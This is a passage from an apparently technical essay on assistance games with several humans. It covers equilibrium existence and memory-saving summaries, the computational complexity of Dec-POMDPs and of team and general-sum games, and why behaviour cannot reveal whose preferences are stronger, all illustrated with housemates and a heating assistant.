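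Unilateral sufficiency preserves all the payoffs of Nash and sequential equilibria, but not those of every weaker concept. Tang and colleagues construct a game in which Bob can gain 0.2 at Alice's expense, but then loses 1 if he picks the same action as she does. Alice could deter him by choosing each of her three actions with probability 1/3. To justify this, she must draw opposite conclusions about Bob depending on a private coin toss that has nothing to do with him. Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium permits such conclusions after an event that should never happen, but sequential equilibrium doesn't. If Alice's summary leaves out the coin toss, she can no longer justify the threat, but little is lost because the threat depended on beliefs that made no sense.

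### Which summaries work for an assistant

What the housemates and the assistant can safely forget depends on how preferences behave. In the table below, all actions are public, the game is finite, and s is the public state.

| Preferences | What human i can use | What this guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows them | s | At least one equilibrium |
| New at every step, unrelated to the old ones | The common belief and the current θ_i | At least one equilibrium |
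| Changing gradually, independently for each human | The full public history and the current θ_i | Every equilibrium payoff |
| Fixed and private | The full public history and θ_i | Every equilibrium payoff, but nothing has been left out |

The first two rows describe mutually sufficient summaries. The second row also covers the existence result for strategy-independent beliefs, which Tang and colleagues recover as a special case of their theorem.

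The third row follows from their result for players with independent private states. This result can save a lot of memory. If a housemate's favourite temperature can take five values and may change every day, there are 5^10, or almost ten million, possible sequences over ten days, but the housemate only needs to know today's value and what everyone did in public. If the favourite never changes, the housemate has no old values to forget, so the result saves no memory.

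The players with fixed preferences can't use only s and θ_i, because they also need evidence from earlier moves to predict each other. Suppose Ann's strategy depends only on the current state and her own preference. To predict her next move, Ben needs to know what she probably likes. Her earlier dial turns are evidence about that, but the current state may not record them. The assistant needs the same evidence, and it has no θ_i of its own.

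Adding the common belief to the summary would be the natural remedy, but neither definition covers this belief, because it depends on the players' strategies and so is not a fixed function of the history. Tang and colleagues leave open whether any summary that depends on strategy can guarantee an equilibrium or preserve all the equilibrium payoffs.

### Infinitely many actions or preferences

Nash's theorem assumes finite sets, and without them an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose an assistant lets whichever housemate reports the stronger preference choose the temperature. Each can report any whole number, however large, and the assistant tosses a coin if they tie. Whatever strategy Ben uses, even a random one, Ann can win with a probability as close to 1 as she likes by naming a large enough number, and Ben can do the same to her. But their chances of winning add up to 1, so for any pair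 of strategies, at least one of them wins no more than half the time and could do better by switching, which means no equilibrium exists. If the assistant capped reports at 10, both would report 10 and neither could gain by changing.

This failure comes from unlimited reports and an assistant that follows a fixed rule. An equilibrium can exist even when there are infinitely many possible preferences. In the temperature game, θ_1 and θ_2 can be any numbers between 0 and 1, and the game still has an equilibrium, though not a useful one. The housemates report numbers unrelated to their preferences, and the assistant ignores the reports and chooses 0.5. The finite theorem does not cover infinite sets, so one has to prove existence for the particular game.

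*Common Information Based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (Gupta, Nayyar and colleagues, 2014) studies an important class of two-player games with a fixed number of steps. States, observations and actions can be any real numbers or lists of real numbers. The next state is a weighted sum of the current state and both players' actions, plus normally distributed noise, and each observation is a weighted sum of the state's components, plus more noise. If costs are quadratic and meet some further conditions, exactly one belief-based equilibrium exists, and one can find it by solving a series of linear equations. The game may have other equilibria that are not belief-based.

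Heating a room seems to fit this class well, since the temperature could respond roughly linearly to the dial and the loss (x − θ_i)² is quadratic. Preferences would also have to be normally distributed, rather than uniform as in the temperature game. The main obstacle is that Gupta and colleagues also assume strategy-independent beliefs, so a linear model with normal noise doesn't solve the problem when preferences are fixed and private.

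### Games without a last step

Many assistants will work for a household indefinitely. If later rewards count for less, stopping the analysis at a distant step T does little harm. Suppose all rewards lie between −r̄ and r̄, and the players follow an equilibrium of the T-step game and then do anything at all. A player who deviates can't gain during the first T steps, and can gain at most

2r̄γ^T / (1 − γ)

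afterwards. With r̄ = 1, γ = 0.9 and T = 100, this is about 0.0005, so the strategies are very nearly an equilibrium of the endless game. An assistance game with finite sets and discounting therefore always has approximate equilibria, however small an error one demands. But the players may have to remember all of the first T steps.

A stationary equilibrium, in which each player uses the same rule at every step, would be simpler. Discounted games with finitely many states and actions always have one if everyone sees the state. Housemates whose preferences were public could therefore use rules based on the current state alone. If their preferences are private and the common belief is treated as the state, this theorem no longer applies directly because there are infinitely many states. Even with two possible preferences, a belief can be any probability between 0 and 1. Nayyar and colleagues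 left for future work whether belief-based equilibria exist in games with no final step, even when beliefs don't depend on the players' strategies.

Sang and Maheshwari (2026), in *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, study players who remember only the last ℓ pieces of public and private information. There are finitely many such windows, so the shortened game is finite and has a stationary equilibrium. They then calculate how much a player with a perfect memory could gain by deviating from it in the original game. Collecting the terms of their bound gives, for player i, at most

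2r̄ / (1 − γ)² × [f_i(ℓ) + 4f(ℓ) + 4γg(ℓ)]

Here f(ℓ) bounds the error that a short memory causes in the common belief, and f_i(ℓ) bounds the error it causes in player i's own belief. The last term, g(ℓ), bounds the error in predicting what will become public next. The result assumes that all three bounds shrink to zero as the window gets longer, so old evidence gradually stops mattering.

They give an example that resembles an assistance game. One player has no private information, and its actions influence a hidden global state. Everyone receives the same noisy signal about that state. The other players' private states are redrawn at every step, with probabilities that depend only on the first player's latest action. Under some conditions on the noise, f(ℓ) and f_i(ℓ) both equal α^ℓ for some α below 1, and g(ℓ) is zero. If α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and r̄ = 1, the bound is 1,000 × 0.5^ℓ. Total discounted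 payoffs lie between −10 and 10, so nobody can ever gain more than 20 by deviating, and the bound of about 31 for a five-step window is uninformative. With ten steps, nobody can gain more than about 0.98 by deviating, and with twenty steps, no more than about 0.001.

Applying this bound to an assistance game requires both strategy-independent beliefs and fading evidence, and fixed preferences generally provide neither. Suppose Ben turns up the dial on the first day only if he is keen, and never touches it afterwards whichever type he is. If he turns it up, an assistant with a full record will always know that he is keen. An assistant that remembers only the last ℓ days will return to a probability of 1/2 once the first day drops out of its window, so the error eventually reaches 1/2 however long the window is. If Ben learned his own preference only on the first day, a strict window would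 make him forget it too, though letting him observe it again every morning would avoid this.

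## How much harder the computation becomes

Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game, but it doesn't give a fast way to find one. In general models, planning gets harder when several players have different private information, and harder still when some of them work against the others. The proofs of these results rely on players who keep receiving private observations, but in an assistance game the humans' only private information is their own preferences, which they learn once. A much simpler argument, which needs no private information, shows how disagreement affects the computation in assistance games.

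### Measuring difficulty

Complexity theorists usually study a yes/no version of a planning problem, such as whether any policy has an expected total reward of at least K, and ask how the time or memory needed to answer it grows with n, the length of the problem's description. Finding the best achievable reward is at least as hard, because comparing that reward with K answers the yes/no question.

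| Class | What it takes to settle the question |
|---|---|
| P | Polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps |
| NP | Polynomial time to check a "yes", if someone supplies the right guess |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory, however long the program runs |
| EXP | Exponential time, such as 2^n steps |
| NEXP | Exponential time to check a "yes", if someone supplies the right guess, which may itself be exponentially long |
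| NEXP with an NP oracle, or NEXP^NP | As for NEXP, but the program can also get the answer to any NP question in one step |

Each class contains the ones above it. P is provably smaller than EXP, so some problems in EXP have no polynomial-time algorithm. No one knows whether P equals NP or whether EXP equals NEXP, but a proof that EXP and NEXP differ would also prove that P and NP differ.

A problem is hard for a class if one can efficiently translate every problem in the class into it. It is complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. These labels describe the worst case, so particular examples can be much easier. Malik and colleagues solved the kitchens with six recipes in less than a second.

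### Private observations multiply the policies

For one decision maker, the yes/no planning problem is P-complete in an MDP and PSPACE-complete in a POMDP. Bernstein and colleagues proved that it is NEXP-complete in a Dec-POMDP with two or more players. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore exist for Dec-POMDPs, and any exact method probably takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, on the order of 2 to the power 2^n. These results assume fewer steps than states, and the problems could be harder without such a limit.

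A POMDP is easier to solve because a program can explore the histories one branch at a time and keep only the current branch in memory. This works because the best action after one history doesn't depend on what the decision maker would do after another. In a Dec-POMDP, a player must act the same way in all situations that look the same to that player, so a choice in one branch restricts the choices in others, and the program has to compare whole policies. For a player with two actions and two possible observations, Garrido-Merchán counts about two million deterministic policies for three steps and a 103-digit number of them for five.

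A nondeterministic program, the imaginary kind that always guesses correctly, can write down a joint policy and check its expected reward in exponential time, so the problem is in NEXP. To show that it is also NEXP-hard, Bernstein and colleagues translate a tiling puzzle into it. The puzzle gives a grid size n, a set of tile types, and lists of which types may lie side by side and which may lie one above the other. The task is to decide whether tiles can fill the n-by-n grid with a given type in the top left corner. Because n is written in binary, about twenty digits are enough to describe a grid with a trillion squares, and the puzzle is NEXP-complete.

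The translation works like questioning two suspects in separate rooms:

1. Chance picks two squares at random. It reveals one to player 1 and the other to player 2, one binary digit at a time.
2. Each player names a tile for their own square without knowing the other's.
3. If the squares are the same, the tiles must match. If they are neighbours, the tiles must be allowed next to each other. A tile in the top left corner must be of the given type.
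4. The team gets 0 if the tiles pass these checks and −1 if they fail.

The players can be sure of a reward of 0 only if they have agreed on a correct tiling of the whole grid. If each player saw both squares, they could invent two tiles that fit, even when no complete tiling exists. The game stays small because its state records only how the two squares relate to each other, not their positions. For a grid with 2^20 squares on each side, the game lasts 80 steps before the players answer.

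The players in this game don't disagree, so the difficulty comes entirely from dividing the information between them. A later version of the proof shows that the difficulty remains even if the players' combined observations would reveal the exact state.

### What "whatever the opponents do" adds

Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2007), in *Competition adds complexity*, extended the tiling argument to two opposing teams. They ask whether the first team has policies that give each of its members a positive expected total, whatever the second team does. With two players per team, the question is whether

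there exist π_1, π_2 such that, for all π_3, π_4: V_1 > 0 and V_2 > 0.

For a single team, the question is only whether a good enough joint policy exists, so a program can guess one and calculate its reward. With two teams, the program can guess the first team's policies, but checking the guess means searching the second team's policies for a reply that defeats it. To use the oracle for this search, the program writes out an enlarged game in which the first team's guessed policies are part of the environment and every state records the full history. A damaging reply is short compared with this enlarged description and easy to check, so whether one exists is an NP question that the oracle can answer in one call.

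Goldsmith and Mundhenk prove the lower bound with a game played on two grids. The first team wins if it can tile its grid so that no correct tiling of the second grid starts with the first grid's last row. A correct first tiling earns the first team 1. It loses that 1 if the second team manages to continue the tiling, so its total is positive only when no continuation exists. Deciding whether a team can get a positive total is NEXP^NP-complete for teams of two or more.

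Each team needs two members so that their separate answers can expose a bluff. *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Allen, 2015) removes the need for teammates by changing the question. In Goldsmith and Mundhenk's version, the opponents may harm the first team even when doing so also harms themselves. Allen considers only replies that give the opponents a positive expected total too, and requires that at least one reply lets the first team succeed. In Allen's construction, an opponent can gain something only by naming tiles that fit the first player's, so the two opposing players check each other. This version is NEXP^NP-complete for teams of any size, including one player against one.

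Allen couldn't settle the original question for one player against another. A closely related problem, in which a planner faces an opponent who acts at every step, also lacked an exact classification in May 2026. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) described it in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* as still open, to the best of their knowledge.

| Problem with a limited number of steps | Complexity |
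|---|---|
| MDP: can one decision maker get at least K? | P-complete |
| POMDP: can one decision maker get at least K? | PSPACE-complete |
| Dec-POMDP: can a team get at least K? | NEXP-complete |
| Two teams: can one get a positive reward whatever the other does? | NEXP^NP-complete |

### Different payoffs alone don't add the oracle

Different payoffs alone do not account for the oracle in the last row of the table. Goldsmith and Mundhenk also define a question in which every player has a separate reward function and nobody is an opponent. They ask whether some set of policies gives every player a positive expected total reward. This question stays in NEXP, because a program can guess the policies and calculate each player's total in turn. The oracle is needed only when some players may follow any policy.

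Brice and colleagues give similar evidence for a single planner. Their planner has several reward functions and looks for the policy that maximises the lowest expected total. An assistant that maximises the minimum of the humans' totals has the same objective. The problem remains PSPACE-complete, like an ordinary POMDP, so serving people who want different things is no harder in this sense than serving one person, as long as one planner makes all the decisions. The planner may need to randomise, as when a robot tosses a coin to decide who gets an indivisible cake, but for n reward functions it never has to mix more than n deterministic policies.

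The NEXP^NP results concern what a team can guarantee with a deterministic policy when its opponents can choose their reply to suit that policy, so they aren't about equilibria either. Suppose Ann chooses one of two rooms and gets 3 if she is alone there and −1 if Ben joins her. If Ben knows which room she will choose, he can join her, so no deterministic policy guarantees her a positive payoff. Choosing each room with equal probability guarantees her an expected payoff of 1.

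### Assistance games have less to hide

The tiling proof also doesn't carry over to assistance games as it stands. It depends on private observations that arrive step by step, so each player can receive one of a trillion possible secrets in a short game. In an assistance game, actions and states are public, and human i's only secret is θ_i. If the game's description has to list every possible value of θ_i, a trillion possible secrets require at least a trillion entries.

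When the humans share a payoff, the coordinator's prescription lists one action for each possible preference, and the list doesn't get longer as the game goes on. Suppose two housemates and an assistant play for ten steps, and each housemate has five possible preferences. A program that explores one branch at a time has to store only 11 actions per step (five for each housemate and one for the assistant), or 110 in total. It may have to try very many prescriptions, but it can reuse the same memory for each. So for a fixed number of humans, listed preferences and a limited number of steps, the problem is in PSPACE, and it can't be NEXP-hard unless PSPACE equals NEXP.

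A weaker form of the tiling argument still works. Suppose θ_1 and θ_2 are squares of a grid, each housemate names one tile, and both receive the reward from the tiling game. The problem description then lists every square, and Allen notes that tiling is NP-complete when the grid size is written out at length like this. Solving a single round is therefore NP-hard, even when the two humans agree completely and the assistant has nothing to do.

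*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) shows more generally that the complexity of a team problem depends on its structure, with classes ranging from NEXP-complete down to P. In the simplest class, each player controls a separate part of the world, no player's actions affect another's part, and the team's reward is a sum of separate rewards. The team problem then splits into separate MDPs. Garrido-Merchán reports that a similar problem becomes NP-complete if the players are independent except for a reward that depends on what they do together.

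None of this gives an upper bound on the complexity when humans disagree. The PSPACE argument shows how to find the best prescriptions for a shared payoff, or for a weighted sum of payoffs if the household obeys the prescriptions, but not how to check whether anyone would rather deviate.

### Two humans and a table of payoffs

Every two-player matrix game can be written as an assistance game with two humans. In this assistance game, everyone knows the humans' preferences, the humans act once and at the same time, and the assistant has only one action, which does nothing. Since the humans' reward functions can be anything, their payoffs can form any two-player table, including the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes. A method that solves all assistance games with two humans must therefore also solve all two-player matrix games.

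When the players share a payoff, finding an equilibrium is trivial because a program can scan the payoff table for the largest entry, which is also the best outcome. When their payoffs differ, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, as Chen, Deng, Teng and others proved in the 2000s.

PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists. Nash's theorem guarantees that there is an equilibrium, so the difficulty is finding it. In a simple problem of this kind, a huge network of dots is connected by arrows, with at most one arrow entering and one leaving each dot. Given a dot where a path starts, there must be another dot where a path ends, and the task is to find one. A short program can show the arrows at any given dot, but with 2^100 dots, following the path could take longer than anyone could wait. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is as hard as any in the class. Theorists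 generally believe that PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm but are easier than NP-hard problems.

An assistant that cares about the sum of the payoffs would want an equilibrium with a high total payoff. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) summarises what is known about how hard it is to find one. Gilboa and Zemel proved in 1989 that deciding whether a two-player matrix game has an equilibrium with a total payoff above a given threshold is NP-complete.

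Disagreement does not always make the table hard to solve. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, linear programming, a standard way to optimise a sum subject to linear constraints, finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. The hard games are those with mixed motives, where the players share some interests but conflict on others, such as two housemates who both want a low heating bill but prefer different temperatures.

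Games of pure opposition also become hard to solve when the players form teams. In *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) study two teams with exactly opposite payoffs, whose members randomise independently. An example is a household where two people want the room cool and two want it warm. Although there are only two goals, finding an equilibrium for two players against two is PPAD-complete, as hard as for arbitrary payoffs. This holds even for an approximate equilibrium, as long as the permitted error shrinks polynomially with the size of the game. If the members of each pair could coordinate their random choices, each pair would act as one player and linear programming would work again.

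These results also give a reason to doubt that equilibria predict what people will do. If no fast algorithm can find an equilibrium of some game, it is hard to see how housemates would reliably reach one by reasoning or by trial and error. This objection is weaker for small everyday games, where equilibria are often easy to find.

### Using the same rule forever

Taking turns doesn't make the problem easy if the game goes on indefinitely. Suppose two housemates with known preferences take turns at the dial, and each wants a stationary rule, meaning one that depends only on the current state. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) proves that finding an equilibrium in such rules is PPAD-complete for two players in discounted games. If the game had a fixed last step, it would be easy, because the players could work backwards from that step and pick the best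 action each time. With no last step, each player's best rule today depends on the other's rule tomorrow, which depends on the first player's rule the day after. Even a game with two states, each controlled by one player with two actions, may have no stationary equilibrium unless the players randomise.

In *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022) showed that finding an equilibrium remains PPAD-hard in turn-based games, but their proof needed many players. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang then proved hardness for two players, and showed that even an equilibrium approximated to within some small, unspecified error is hard to find. Hansen and Nie showed that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the problem is still PPAD-hard for any permitted error below about 0.0006. Their result does not rule out efficient methods that accept a larger error.

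With three players, the only stationary equilibrium may involve irrational probabilities, even if every number in the game's description is a fraction. A program then can't write the equilibrium exactly as a list of fractions. Three humans with known preferences can face such a game when the assistant does nothing.

### When a mediator makes it easier

Some of these problems become easier if a trusted mediator coordinates the players. In a correlated equilibrium, the mediator draws a combination of actions from a publicly known distribution and privately tells each player their own action, and no player can gain by deviating if the others comply. If the couple choosing between opera and football let a coin decide, each has an expected payoff of 1.5, compared with 2/3 in the equilibrium where they choose independently at random.

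To be a correlated equilibrium, p must satisfy a set of simple conditions. For every action a that the mediator might recommend to player 1, and every alternative a′,

Σ_b p(a, b) × [R_1(a, b) − R_1(a′, b)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over player 2's actions b. Player 2 needs the same conditions. All of them are linear in the probabilities p(a, b), so linear programming can find a correlated equilibrium, and even the one with the highest total payoff, in polynomial time. If each player has 100 actions, there are 10,000 unknown probabilities and 9,900 conditions per player, which an ordinary computer can handle. In a Nash equilibrium, p must also be the product of two independent distributions, and this makes the conditions nonlinear.

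| Payoffs in a two-player table | Any Nash equilibrium | A Nash equilibrium with a high total | The best correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Find the largest entry | Find the largest entry | Find the largest entry |
| Exactly opposite | Polynomial time | The total is always 0 | The total is always 0 |
| Anything else | PPAD-complete in general | NP-complete in general | Polynomial time |

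An assistant could act as the mediator, but the computational advantage of having one is less certain in games with many steps. Garrido-Merchán describes results by Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang for games with a public state. The results concern coarse correlated equilibria, in which players decide whether to obey before they hear their recommendation. Finding such an equilibrium is still PPAD-hard, under an additional conjecture about PPAD, if the mediator must use the same rule at every step, but a polynomial-time method exists if the rule may change over time. For example, when the last step is known, the mediator can work backwards from it and solve one linear program for each state at each step.

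When players also have private information, the difficulty of computing a correlated equilibrium depends on how the mediator gives its advice. Cheval and colleagues study games in which players never forget what they have seen or done. If the mediator gives a recommendation at each decision, finding one correlated equilibrium takes polynomial time, but deciding whether any correlated equilibrium reaches a given total payoff is NP-complete.

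If the mediator instead gives each player a complete plan before the game starts, the same question becomes PSPACE-hard when there may be many players. For Nash equilibria in these games, it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That problem is in PSPACE but is probably easier than the hardest problems there, so Nash equilibria, which are usually harder to compute than correlated equilibria, are probably easier here. In the small game that Cheval and colleagues built for their proof, the best correlated equilibrium requires the mediator to draw from an exponentially long list of plans.

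### Undecidability begins with one decision maker

A problem is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case, however much time it has. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that planning in POMDPs without a last step is undecidable. Brice and colleagues cite this result for exact planning, whether or not later rewards count for less. A POMDP is the one-player case of both Dec-POMDPs and partially observable stochastic games, so without a last step these are undecidable too, whether or not the players' goals conflict.

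Discounting makes an approximate answer possible, because rewards after a distant step add so little to the total that a program can ignore them. The undecidability proof is for general POMDPs, so it doesn't automatically apply to an assistance game, where the hidden preferences stay fixed.

### One human is already hard

A human and an assistant can face a hard problem even when they want exactly the same thing. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove this for a game with a single exchange, in which the human's action serves only as a signal.

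Suppose a remote control has two buttons, and the assistant can run one of three heating programmes. The human has one of six equally likely preferences. Programme A suits preferences 1, 2 and 3, programme B suits 4, 5 and 6, and programme C suits 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both players get 1 if the programme suits the human and 0 if it doesn't. The assistant can attach one programme to each button, so the players have to find the pair that suits the most preferences. The best pair is A and B, which together suit all six.

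With many programmes and k buttons, this is the maximum coverage problem of choosing k sets that together contain as many elements as possible. A simple method is to keep adding the set that covers the most new elements. In the example, it starts with C and then adds A or B, for a success rate of 5/6. At each step, some set in the best collection would cover at least 1/k of the shortfall between what the method has covered so far and the best total. The set the method adds covers at least as many new elements, so after k choices the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the best total, which is less than 1/e. The method therefore always covers at least 1 − 1/e of the best total, or about 63%.

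Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing any larger share is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use the translation above to extend this result to assistance games, where it is NP-hard to compute a pair of policies guaranteed to earn more than 63% of the best possible reward, even when one planner chooses both.

For the same reason, no efficient algorithm that learns over repeated rounds can guarantee a larger share unless RP equals NP. If one did, one could run it on randomly drawn preferences and use the policies it learned to solve the coverage problem. RP is the class of yes/no problems that a fast randomised program can solve without ever wrongly answering "yes", and theorists generally expect it to be smaller than NP.

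In this game, though, only the best equilibrium is hard to find. In one equilibrium, the human always presses the same button and the assistant runs programme C whatever the human presses. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because the button presses have no effect and C suits more preferences than either alternative. This equilibrium succeeds four times out of six, and an algorithm can find it by counting how many preferences each programme suits. But for two humans with different payoffs, finding any equilibrium, even a poor one, can be PPAD-hard.

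## Behaviour does not reveal whose preferences are stronger

To maximise the sum of the housemates' payoffs, an assistant has to know how much a warm room matters to Ben compared with how much a cool one matters to Ann. Suppose both of them behave honestly, the assistant can watch them for as long as it likes, and computing power is unlimited. The assistant still can't learn this from what they do. The argument has three premises:

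1. Multiplying all of a person's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change what that person chooses. If R_i becomes a_i·R_i + b_i, with a_i > 0, human i still ranks all plans in the same order. (For the constant, this assumes that nobody can change how long the game lasts.)
2. With one human, such a change doesn't affect the assistant's best policy either, because the policy that is best for R is also best for a·R + b.
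3. With several humans, the best policy for the sum depends on the ratios between the multipliers a_i.

Many different sets of payoffs therefore fit the same behaviour equally well but imply different actions for the assistant. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) uses this argument against adding up reward functions inferred from behaviour. The idea that behaviour does not reveal whose preferences are stronger is much older. Levy and Peart (2016) quote the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who suggests that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, and that nobody could ever find out if it were more sensitive to everything in the same proportion.

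In the dial game, turning up the dial revealed whether warmth was worth 7 to Ben or only 1, provided he lost enough by turning it. This worked only because, in the model, the keen and the mild Ben lost the same amount. A third Ben might value warmth at 1 and lose only 1/14 by turning up the dial, instead of 0.5. All his payoffs would be one seventh of the keen Ben's, so the two would make the same choices in every situation, including strategic ones. Yet the assistant should warm the room for the keen Ben, because 7 is more than Ann's 5, and keep it cool for the third.

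The second premise needs a qualification, because the scale of the payoffs can matter while the assistant is still unsure what its only human wants. Suppose it thinks the housemate likes the room cool with probability 0.6 and warm with probability 0.4. If satisfying either preference is worth 1, the assistant should choose cool. If the designer had made the warm-lover's payoffs twice as large, warm would have an expected value of 0.8, compared with 0.6 for cool, and the assistant should choose warm. With one person, more evidence solves this problem because the assistant eventually learns which temperature the housemate likes. With Ann and Ben, it can know exactly what each of them likes and still not know which temperature to choose.

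### What choices do reveal

Choices can show how strongly a person feels about one thing compared with another. Fickinger and colleagues give an example with three actions, worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one human and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to the other. The middle action has the highest total value, 0.8, although it is neither human's favourite. If it were worth only 0.2 to each of them, its total would be 0.4, and either of the other actions would be better, with a total of 0.6. Each human's ranking would be the same in both cases, so rankings alone can't show which action has the highest total. But the assistant could offer each human a choice between the middle action and a coin toss between their best and worst actions. The coin toss is worth 0.3, so they would choose the middle action if it was worth 0.4 and the coin toss if it was worth 0.2.

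Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly what such data leave open. They treat two reward functions as equivalent if both would produce the same data. The data are sufficient for a task if equivalent reward functions always lead to the same solution. When the data are a person's choices between lotteries over whole courses of action, three kinds of change produce an equivalent reward function:

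- changing the reward for something that can never happen;
- adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state that has the same value in every starting state;
- multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

The first two are harmless even when the assistant adds up several people's payoffs. In the second, the added terms cancel from one step to the next, so the value of every course of action changes by the same amount, −Φ(s_0), where s_0 is the starting state. Only the multipliers cause trouble. Each of the N humans has one, and multiplying all N multipliers by the same positive number doesn't change which course of action is best, so N − 1 ratios remain unknown.

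Observing people in more situations doesn't determine these ratios. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a person who chooses somewhat randomly but favours better actions. In a single environment, many reward functions explain this behaviour, because an action may be attractive for its immediate reward or for what it leads to. They prove that observing the person in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can identify the reward function up to an additive constant. But the theorem assumes that the observer knows how noisy the person's choices are. They contrast this with earlier results showing that when people choose without noise, even a well-chosen set of environments doesn't determine the multiplier.

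### Can mistakes show strength?

This suggests an objection. People are more likely to choose carelessly when little is at stake, so the assistant might learn how strong a preference is from how consistently someone acts on it. A common model is the Boltzmann-rational human, who picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value). The higher β is, the more reliably this person picks the better action. With two options,

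log-odds of choosing the better option = β × (difference in value)

where the log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Skalse and colleagues show that in this model, noisy comparisons reveal more about rewards than perfect ones, because the frequency of mistakes depends on the size of the difference. But they too take β as given.

Suppose Ann chooses option A over option B 73% of the time, a log-odds of 1, and Ben chooses B over A 95% of the time, a log-odds of 3. At least two explanations fit these figures:

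| | Ann's β | Ann's gain from A | Ben's β | Ben's gain from B | Better for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally reliable | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | B |
| Ann is erratic, Ben is careful | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | A |

Both rows predict the same frequencies for every choice Ann and Ben could face, if their other payoffs change in the same proportion. In general, A is better if Ben's β is more than three times Ann's. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, notes that choices identify only the product of β and the scale of the rewards, so one can't determine the right β without first fixing the scale. The same problem arises in games, where, according to *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), a highly rational player with little at stake looks the same as an irrational player with a lot at stake.

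If Ann and Ben wanted the same thing, the assistant could learn whose choices are more reliable. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) studies workers who compare pairs of items and share one reward function but have different values of β. If one worker's log-odds are three times another's, that worker's β must be three times as large, because the difference in value is the same for both. Only a common multiplier remains unknown, and it can be set arbitrarily without changing which item is best. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) similarly estimates a scale that varies between people and interprets it as rationality or expertise. If people want different things, that scale could just as well measure how much they care.

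Giving Ann and Ben a test with known stakes would not let us measure β separately. If they earn a euro for each correct answer, we can infer from their mistakes only β times the value of a euro to each of them. Combining this with their choices about the heating, we can work out how many euros A is worth to Ann and B is worth to Ben, but not whether a euro matters more to one of them than to the other.

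Even if everyone had the same known β, people's mistakes could be a poor measure of how strong their preferences are. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. People would prefer the corrected version almost every time in both cases, so the model would treat the two corrections as equally important.

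The inferred strength also depends on the form of the noise. If mistakes followed a normal distribution instead, Ben's preference would appear about 2.7 times as strong as Ann's rather than 3 times.

Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. Pitis considers eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of one another, and calculates that a Boltzmann-rational chooser would pick a paraphrase 91% of the time. A real person might see only two different replies and choose each one half the time, which means choosing the eleventh reply ten times as often as any particular paraphrase. An observer using the Boltzmann model would conclude that the person preferred the eleventh reply, with log-odds of 2.3, when they were indifferent.

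### The prior decides

In Bayesian terms, let θ and θ′ be two hypotheses about everyone's preferences and reliability. After the assistant has observed some behaviour D,

P(θ | D) / P(θ′ | D) = [P(θ) / P(θ′)] × [P(D | θ) / P(D | θ′)]

If the hypotheses predict the same behaviour, the last factor is always 1, and the odds between them stay where the designer set them.

Suppose the two rows of the table are the only possibilities, and one designer gives the first row a probability of 0.8. That probability is still 0.8 after a million observations. The expected advantage of B is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4, so this designer's assistant chooses B. A second designer gives the first row a probability of 0.2. The expected advantage of B is then 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4, so the second designer's assistant chooses A. Both assistants predict Ann's and Ben's behaviour equally well, so no further observation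 can show which is right.

A less restrictive prior doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the designer treats the logarithms of each person's β and gain as independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Unlimited observations determine the product of β and the gain, which is 1 for Ann and 3 for Ben. But there is still a 90% probability that Ann's gain is between about 0.3 and 3.2, and a 29% probability that it is larger than Ben's. If the designer had assumed that people hardly differ in reliability, the probability that Ann's gain is larger would be close to zero.

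### Assuming that people are alike

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that there is no way to compare different people's satisfactions, but he didn't conclude that we should stop comparing them. In a passage quoted by Mises Wire, he says the claim that social welfare has increased depends on assuming that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, first published in 1938, Robbins (1997) calls the practical implications of the dispute over such comparisons very slender. That may be true for economists advising a government, who can state the assumption and let others argue about it. But the designer of an assistant that maximises a sum has to build some comparison into it, because the sum is undefined without one.

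John Harsanyi, whose "types" appeared earlier, was more optimistic. He thought we can compare the strength of people's preferences by imagining ourselves with another person's tastes and circumstances, because human minds work in broadly similar ways. An assistant could use this idea as a prior that people with similar bodies and histories probably have payoffs on similar scales. That prior may well be reasonable, but it needs support from something other than the choices the assistant observes.

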